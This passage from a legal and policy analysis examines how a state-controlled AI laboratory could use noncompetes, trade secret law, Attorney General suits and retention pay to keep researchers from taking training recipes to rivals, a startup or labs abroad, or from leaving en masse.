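If an agency did persuade a researcher to sign a noncompete, the agreement would be governed by federal common law, the rules that federal judges develop where Congress has not acted. *Boyle* confirms that federal law governs the government's rights under its own contracts. Courts sometimes borrow state law when there is no need for a uniform national rule, so a judge might still apply California's rule. The judge might instead prefer the reasonableness test that most states use, especially if the laboratory had sites in several states. The researcher's best argument would probably be that the agency had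 no authority to make the agreement.

State law would normally still govern a noncompete between a private operator and its own employee. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely* that federal common law rarely applies to disputes purely between private parties.

### Can the United States own a training recipe?

A laboratory can also rely on trade secret law, but only the owner of a secret can sue under the DTSA. The act defines an owner as a "person or entity" with rightful title to the secret or a license in it, as National Law Review notes. Courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government, but "entity" may well include it, because section 1833 of the same chapter mentions a "governmental entity of the United States" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2018). This is an inference from the wording, and no court appears to have settled the point.

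The secret must also relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. A model that the government sold to businesses would meet this requirement, but one that ran only on a classified military network might not.

A state-controlled lab could also have trouble keeping its methods secret, because anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets that an agency obtained from a "person." The law professor David Levine has pointed out that the federal government is not a person in this sense, so it can't use the exemption for its own secrets, according to an account from Elon University. Other exemptions protect classified information and some confidential commercial information, and Congress lets federal laboratories withhold certain results of joint research with companies for up to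 five years. But if no exemption covered a recipe, the agency could hardly claim it as a trade secret. The trade secret chapter does not affect lawful disclosures under the act, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction with other laws*.

State law may give the government more protection as an owner of trade secrets. Elon University reports from another talk that Levine uses "government trade secrets" for information that governments create and that courts or attorneys general have accepted as trade secrets. Elon University's *David Levine publishes “The People’s Trade Secrets?* gives examples including the content of public school exams and changes to voting machines. Levine finds it strange that the public should have secrets it can't see. California's trade secret statute counts a government agency as a "person," so the United States might be able to sue under it. But *Whyte* would then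 apply, and under that decision the researcher's memory and new job are not enough for an injunction.

The government often doesn't own the trade secrets at a contractor-run laboratory. Holland & Knight (2020) explains that when a contractor delivers a trade secret to an agency, the agency may get a license with unlimited rights but usually does not own the secret. The DTSA also treats a licensee as an owner, so the license might be enough for the government to sue.

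The contractor has the reverse problem if its contract gives ownership to the government. Most states let a company sue over a secret that it merely possesses, but the federal act is stricter, as the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law explains in discussing *Snyder v. Beam*, a federal appeals court decision. A contractor in that position should ask for an express license to the recipe, because without one it may have only a state claim.

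The DTSA gives private companies no right to sue over otherwise lawful activity by a federal agency. A company that lost a pretraining researcher to a federal laboratory would therefore find it harder to sue under the act than if the researcher had left for OpenAI.

### Suits by the Attorney General

Section 1836(a) lets the Attorney General seek "appropriate injunctive relief against any violation of this chapter" (U.S. Code, 2010), even if the government doesn't own the secret. The provision dates from 1996, twenty years before Congress gave private owners the right to sue in subsection (b).

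The rule that a judge may not block a new job is also in subsection (b), and it applies to actions "brought under this subsection." Read literally, it does not cover suits by the Attorney General, which are brought under subsection (a). Congress rewrote the section in 2016 without adding such a limit to subsection (a), which supports the literal reading. However, relief under subsection (a) must be "appropriate," and a judge could decide that blocking a job is not appropriate when Congress has forbidden it in every private suit. No court appears to have decided the question, and almost nothing has been published about it. The literal reading seems more likely to be right, but a cautious judge could avoid the issue by restricting the researcher's projects instead.

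The word "violation" is a bigger obstacle for the government. This chapter's violations are economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, including attempts and conspiracies. The Attorney General would presumably need to prove a violation only by the lower civil standard, but would still have to show that the researcher meant to commit the crime. Unlike subsection (b), subsection (a) does not mention threatened misappropriation. A researcher who remembers a recipe and has told nobody has committed no crime, so the Attorney General would have no violation to enjoin.

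The best-known use of this power concerned memory chips. In *United States' Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice sued the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, the Chinese state-backed company Fujian Jinhua and an executive, Chen Zhengkun. Chen had run a Taiwanese subsidiary of the American company Micron until July 2015 and joined UMC that September. According to the complaint, UMC then hired Micron employees, one of whom had taken more than 900 confidential files, and passed the technology to Jinhua. The government valued the eight trade secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion.

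Chen had become Jinhua's president by the time of the suit, but the government did not ask the court to remove him. It asked for an order against using or passing on Micron's secrets and against exporting chips made with them to the United States. The request fits the view that the Attorney General should restrict information rather than jobs, but it is weak evidence of the limits of the Attorney General's power, since an American court could not easily have removed the president of a Chinese company.

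The case never produced a ruling on those limits. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed to drop the civil suit against UMC while continuing the one against Jinhua. A court later found Jinhua not guilty of the criminal charges, Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

Prosecutors can use section 1836(a) without bringing a criminal case. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived *1138. Civil Proceedings* recommends an injunction to prevent further disclosure during an investigation, or when the conduct does not justify prosecution. The government could therefore act quickly against a researcher who had copied a laboratory's files, whether or not it controlled the laboratory.

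### Constitutional limits on a government employer

Unlike a private employer, the government has to respect the constitutional rights of its staff. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred federal employees from taking pay for speeches and articles. The plaintiffs included a mail handler who lectured on the Quaker religion and an aerospace engineer who lectured on Black history. The Court struck down the ban for employees below the senior ranks. Because the law discouraged so much speech in advance, the government had to show that its interests outweighed those of the employees and their potential audiences, and that the harms it feared were real rather than conjecture.

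This balancing test would matter most if a federal laboratory forbade its staff, during or after their employment, to publish or discuss unclassified research. A noncompete restricts work more than speech, so a court would probably examine it less strictly. But a promise never to reveal anything learned at the laboratory would restrict speech, and the government would have to explain why the promise needed to be so broad.

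The government has more freedom when secrecy is central to the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for review, although he had promised to do so. The Supreme Court gave the government all of his profits from the book, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information. *Snepp* shows that courts will enforce a federal employee's promise of secrecy quite harshly, but the officer's promise did not stop him from taking any particular job.

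The Fifth Amendment's due process clause also gives people some protection in practicing their profession. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer at a defense contractor, lost his job and could no longer work in his field after the government revoked his security clearance. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorized the government to revoke his clearance without letting him confront his accusers. A researcher could raise much the same objection against an agency that used a vague power to keep them out of the AI industry.

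The protection is limited, though. In *Conn v. Gabbert* (1999), the Court noted that its earlier decisions concerned complete bans on practicing an occupation, not brief interruptions. Courts would probably uphold a paid six-month restriction that came with notice and a fair chance to contest it. Barring a pretraining specialist from every frontier developer for several years would be much harder to defend, because the specialist might have nowhere else to do that work.

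These limits would bind a lab that is a government agency, and probably one that is a government corporation, but not every state-controlled lab. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. An existing company that the government bought a majority of would not fit that description. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that even Fannie Mae was not part of the government, since federal control of it was temporary. A contractor's ordinary employment decisions are usually private too, unless the government orders them.

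A California researcher's protection would therefore depend on the employer. At a federal agency, the researcher would probably lose the protection of section 16600 but could rely on the Constitution. At a private company that the government controlled, the researcher would most likely keep the protection of section 16600 but be unable to rely on the Constitution.

### What Congress could change

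Congress could settle most of this with a short statute that either exempts a laboratory's operator from section 16600 or makes every state-controlled lab comply with it. Thomas noted in *Hencely* that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to, and cited a law about suits against contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. In the 1943 milk decision, the Court likewise accepted that Congress could exempt sales to the government from state price rules.

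Congress could give an agency the authority it now seems to lack to restrict where former employees work. The law on former intelligence staff covers designated positions for a fixed period and allows waivers. A similar law for a federal AI laboratory could apply only to people who know current training recipes and require full pay while the restriction lasts. Courts would find such a law easier to uphold than one that covered every employee. Congress could also make smaller changes, such as stating in the Defend Trade Secrets Act that the United States can own a trade secret, protecting the government's own recipes from public records requests, and specifying whether the Attorney General may ask a judge to stop someone from taking a job.

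Congress could override California's ban on noncompetes without the government owning or controlling a laboratory. Its power to regulate interstate commerce lets it set a single rule for every frontier developer. Taking over a laboratory just to keep its researchers would be a very expensive way to gain the power to enforce noncompetes, which Congress could give to private owners. In either case, a bill would probably take months to pass, and researchers who disliked it could leave before it took effect.

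## Five departures from a state-controlled lab

The San Francisco researcher now works for a state-controlled lab and still remembers its training recipe. If Congress has passed no special law for the lab, the government must rely mostly on the contracts and lawsuits available to any employer, along with the Attorney General's power to sue over trade secret crimes. How well these work depends first on where the researcher goes and what they take.

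### To an American rival, with memory only

In California, a researcher at a contractor or a partly government-owned company could start at a rival the day after leaving, because a noncompete would be void. Under the DTSA, a judge can't block the job, and can't limit its duties merely because of what the researcher knows. The employer would still have the nondisclosure agreement, but to get an injunction it would need evidence that the researcher threatened to use or disclose its secrets, such as a message offering to rerun its training recipe. The judge could then forbid using or disclosing the recipe for as long as it stayed secret and valuable, which might be about a year.

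In New York, the same employer could have asked for a noncompete. A court there would probably enforce a paid noncompete for up to a year if it named the rivals and covered only pretraining. Florida allows noncompetes of up to four years. Without a noncompete, an Illinois judge might keep the researcher out of the new job for about five months, as in *PepsiCo*, but would probably first want evidence that the researcher had been dishonest or had taken confidential information.

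A federal agency would be less able to keep its researchers than a private company in Florida. California can't void an agency's noncompetes, but the agency seems to have no authority to impose them in any state. It could ask a judge to enforce a promise of secrecy, but the Attorney General couldn't help, because remembering a recipe is not a crime. Turning a private New York laboratory into an agency could therefore leave the government with weaker restraints than the company had, unless the government lawfully took over the company's contracts.

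### To a rival, with files

A researcher who copies the recipe or the model's weights before leaving gives any of these employers a strong case, in California as elsewhere. Within days, a judge could order the researcher to return the files, let experts search their devices and stay off related work until the files were gone. The order against Xuechen Li required all three. A temporary restraining order issued without notice normally lasts up to 14 days, though a judge can extend it, and a preliminary injunction can last until trial. In a state that enforces noncompetes, the employer could also sue under any valid noncompete.

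The DTSA also allows civil seizure, in which federal officers take a laptop or drive without warning its owner. The statute, as published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, allows this only in extraordinary circumstances. The laboratory must show, among other things, that the researcher has the secret, would hide or destroy the material if warned, and would not obey an ordinary court order. The judge must hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure does not help when the researcher carries the secret only in memory.

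Only the owner of a secret can ask for civil seizure, and it is unsettled whether a federal agency counts as an owner. That question matters less here than in a case about what a researcher remembers, because the Attorney General can sue to stop a theft and prosecutors can bring charges, as they can for a private laboratory. If the files belong to the United States, the researcher may also face charges of stealing government property.

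### To a startup, with four colleagues

Five people who leave together may remember nearly the whole recipe. In California, a contractor or a partly owned company couldn't enforce a promise not to start a competing business, and probably couldn't enforce one not to recruit colleagues. If one of the five recruited the other four while still employed, the company could sue for disloyalty and might win damages. A New York judge could enforce valid noncompetes against all five and forbid further recruiting for a year or two, as Judge Oetken did in Palantir's case. But a recruiting ban wouldn't stop the four who have already left.

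The DTSA may protect founders slightly less than employees. It forbids orders that keep someone from entering an "employment relationship," and a founder who draws no salary might struggle to show that starting a company is one. This hardly matters in California, because the DTSA also forbids injunctions that conflict with a state law against restraints on a lawful "profession, trade, or business." It could matter in New York, and courts do not appear to have settled the question.

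A trade secret suit is also more dangerous for a startup than for a large rival. The startup has no earlier models, so very fast progress would look suspicious, as it did in *WeRide*. It also needs to raise a great deal of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Investors asked for even a small part of that might wait for the suit to end, so the laboratory could gain several months without winning a court order.

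An agency couldn't forbid the startup, though federal conflict-of-interest law would restrict the researchers before they left. It is a crime for a civil servant to take part in government decisions that affect their own business. But that rule wouldn't stop the five from training a model after they left.

### To a laboratory abroad

Section 1837 extends the federal trade secret chapter to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under American law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. It therefore covers an American who explains the recipe to new colleagues in London, even if everything happens there. If the researcher worked in San Francisco on a temporary visa and has since gone home, the laboratory has to find an act in the United States. Copying files there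 would count, but learning the recipe at work would not, because that was lawful.

The leading case is *Motorola v. Hytera*. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who took thousands of files with them. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) explains that a single act in the United States can allow damages for all the worldwide sales that the misappropriation caused. Hytera met this requirement by marketing the radios at American trade shows. The Seventh Circuit upheld $135.8 million in compensatory and $271.6 million in punitive damages under the DTSA, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*.

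Clifner (2026), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, argues that the court wrongly equated "offense" with "misappropriation," and that "offense" should mean the improper acquisition of a secret. On that reading, selling a finished model to Americans wouldn't by itself bring a foreign laboratory's worldwide conduct under the act, because the acquisition would already be over. The act's text partly supports this, since the chapter's criminal sections don't list "use" among the forbidden acts. But the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2025, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Rejects Request to Review the Extraterritorial Reach* reported, so the decision is the main authority for now.

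Even if section 1837 applies, an American injunction is hard to enforce abroad. Foreign courts are generally more willing to enforce another country's money judgments than its orders about what someone may do, and English courts have traditionally enforced only foreign judgments for a fixed sum. An American judge can impose fines for contempt, but fines mean little to a researcher with no property in the United States and no plan to return. A New York noncompete with worldwide reach would have the same weakness.

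A company that does business in the United States has much more reason to obey an American court than a laboratory that sells nothing there. Hytera had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer radios didn't infringe Motorola's rights. The judge in Chicago, Martha Pacold, ordered Hytera to stop pursuing that case. When it continued, she suspended its radio sales worldwide, as National Law Review recounts. On April 2, 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2024) set a fine of $1 million a day. Five days later, the Shenzhen court let Hytera withdraw the case. Urgent Communications' *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions* reports that the appeals court then lifted the sales ban because it had become "only punitive."

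Foreign litigation could also expose the secret. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in an order a week earlier that the Shenzhen court had asked Motorola to produce its source code and trade secrets as evidence. A state-controlled lab could hardly give a foreign court its training recipe to prove what a researcher knew. Litigation is also slow. Motorola sued in 2017, and in July 2024 the appeals court sent the question of a permanent injunction back to the trial judge.

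When a researcher moves abroad, the type of state-controlled lab they leave makes little difference. The type of foreign lab they join matters more, because giving the recipe to one that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors could be economic espionage. Secrecy law and export controls would matter more for such a move than private law. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department briefly placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

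### Out of AI altogether

A researcher who retires or becomes a schoolteacher competes with nobody, so a noncompete wouldn't apply in any state, and a judge would have no competing job to restrict. The researcher would still be bound by the promise of secrecy, so any of the employers could seek a court order if the researcher threatened to publish the recipe.

Only financial tools apply regardless of what the researcher does next. A company can keep unvested stock, and an agency can demand repayment of a recruitment bonus. But many people at frontier laboratories can afford to lose this money. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, and holders could already exercise about half of that, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

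| Departure | Federal agency, any state | Contractor or partly owned company, California | Same company where noncompetes are enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rival, memory only | No apparent authority for a noncompete; order against using the recipe if there is a threat | Order against using the recipe, while it stays secret, if there is a threat | Noncompete, probably up to one year in New York and four in Florida |
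| Rival, with files | Return of files within days; limits on related work, possibly until trial; Attorney General's suit or prosecution | Same, and possibly seizure of devices | Same as California, plus any valid noncompete |
| Startup with four colleagues | No bar on the startup; order against using secrets if there is a threat | Damages for disloyal recruiting; order against using secrets if there is a threat | Noncompetes against all five; ban on further recruiting for a year or two |
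| Laboratory abroad | Section 1837 may apply, but orders are hard to enforce | Same | Noncompete may apply on paper, with the same difficulty |
| Leaves AI | Promise of secrecy; repayment of some bonuses | Promise of secrecy; loss of unvested stock and unpaid bonuses | Same as California |

### What the government could buy

Unvested stock is probably a California laboratory's strongest hold on its employees. At the end of June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of restricted stock (shares it delivers later if conditions are met) still to record as an expense, over an average of about 2.1 years. That is roughly $4.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees, though the real distribution is surely very uneven. Companies give up some of this hold to recruit people. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI sped up vesting for new employees, which makes an offer more attractive but leaves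 them with less to lose by quitting.

A partly government-owned company could keep paying employees in stock. An agency has no stock to give, and most civil servants can't receive more than roughly $250,000 a year, including bonuses. If the government turned a laboratory into an agency, it would lose much of its power to keep people unless Congress passed a law allowing it to replace several million dollars of stock per person with cash.

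Employers can still offer retention bonuses under California's stay-or-pay ban if they delay payment instead of paying upfront and demanding the money back from people who leave. Greenberg Traurig's *California Claws Back* (2025) suggests paying in installments or on the retention date. An employee who was promised $4 million at the end of two years and quit after eighteen months would get none of it. A rival can still match the bonus, and some people leave anyway. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

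If the government bought a whole laboratory, it could also ask the selling shareholders for noncompetes under the sale-of-business exception. That exception covers owners of stock, so an employee who held only unexercised options or undelivered shares would not clearly qualify. The government would need such employees to become shareholders before the sale. The people most opposed to the takeover would be the least likely to sign, and they may be the ones the government most wants to keep.

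### A year of garden leave for 200 researchers

The cost of paid notice is easier to estimate. Kabir puts Anthropic's average cost per employee at $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year of paid notice would cost $1,283,040 per person, or about $257 million for 200 people.

That includes stock, benefits and payroll taxes. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* estimates that stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.711 billion. If stock stopped vesting during the leave, the cost would fall to about $461,000 per person, or $92 million for all 200. Few researchers would accept those terms if a rival offered full pay.

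The average also covers all of Anthropic's staff, and pretraining researchers probably earn more. At OpenAI, stock alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that most frontier researchers earn about a million dollars a year and the stars earn over $30 million. If ten of the 200 cost $30 million each and the rest cost the Anthropic average, the total would be about $544 million.

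Even that is only about eleven days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in early 2026. The laboratory's greater loss is the 200 years of research work that it pays for but doesn't get. In California, the researchers could probably also give up the pay and join a rival immediately, so the laboratory would need their continuing agreement as well as the money.

### If everyone resigns

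Private law looks much weaker if the whole workforce leaves at once. Restraints on work depend on a competitor, a protectable secret and a willing court, and all three might be missing after a mass resignation. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days. Legal restraints don't seem to have played a part, but Microsoft already had a license to much of OpenAI's technology, which made it an unusual destination.

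People who resign in protest might not join a competitor, at least at first. If the government controlled every frontier laboratory in the country, there would be no American competitor for a noncompete to cover. But if private rivals remained, they would start making offers immediately, and a noncompete could apply to anyone who accepted.

The argument is weaker on secrecy. A recipe remains secret when 200 people who promised to protect it change jobs, although tracing a leak to one of them becomes much harder. The recipe also loses value with time, and a laboratory without researchers won't develop a better one.

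A court would probably be reluctant to keep 200 people out of their profession. A New York judge would have to weigh the harm to the public, and the DTSA doesn't allow such an order. If most of the staff went to one company, the laboratory could sue that company, as Apple sued OpenAI, and seek limits on particular projects. If they scattered among a dozen employers, the laboratory might need a dozen suits. Even if it won every suit, the courts couldn't order the staff to return to work there.

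But the government may not need to keep everyone. Epoch AI points out that frontier laboratories can run only so many large experiments, so several good researchers can't easily replace one with better judgment about which to run. The top researchers also remember the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't done. Keeping ten of them from a rival for six months would cost $150 million at $30 million a year each, but in a close race it could be worth far more. A former DeepMind employee quoted by TechRepublic called a year's wait "forever in AI."

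This reply is good when the main aim is to protect a current recipe. It is less convincing about talent, because Epoch AI also argues that small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in pay. If the top researchers are only slightly better than their colleagues, a rival loses little by waiting for them. The delay is also hardest to get in some of the places where the government would want it. A New York company could use narrow, paid noncompetes, but a California company would mostly have to persuade each researcher to accept the delay, and an agency would probably need a new law.

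The reply also depends on enough people staying. If ten researchers leave and 190 remain, six months may be long enough to finish the next model before the old recipe reaches a rival. If all 200 leave, delaying the ten best would slow the rival down, but the government would still have nobody to carry out its own training run.
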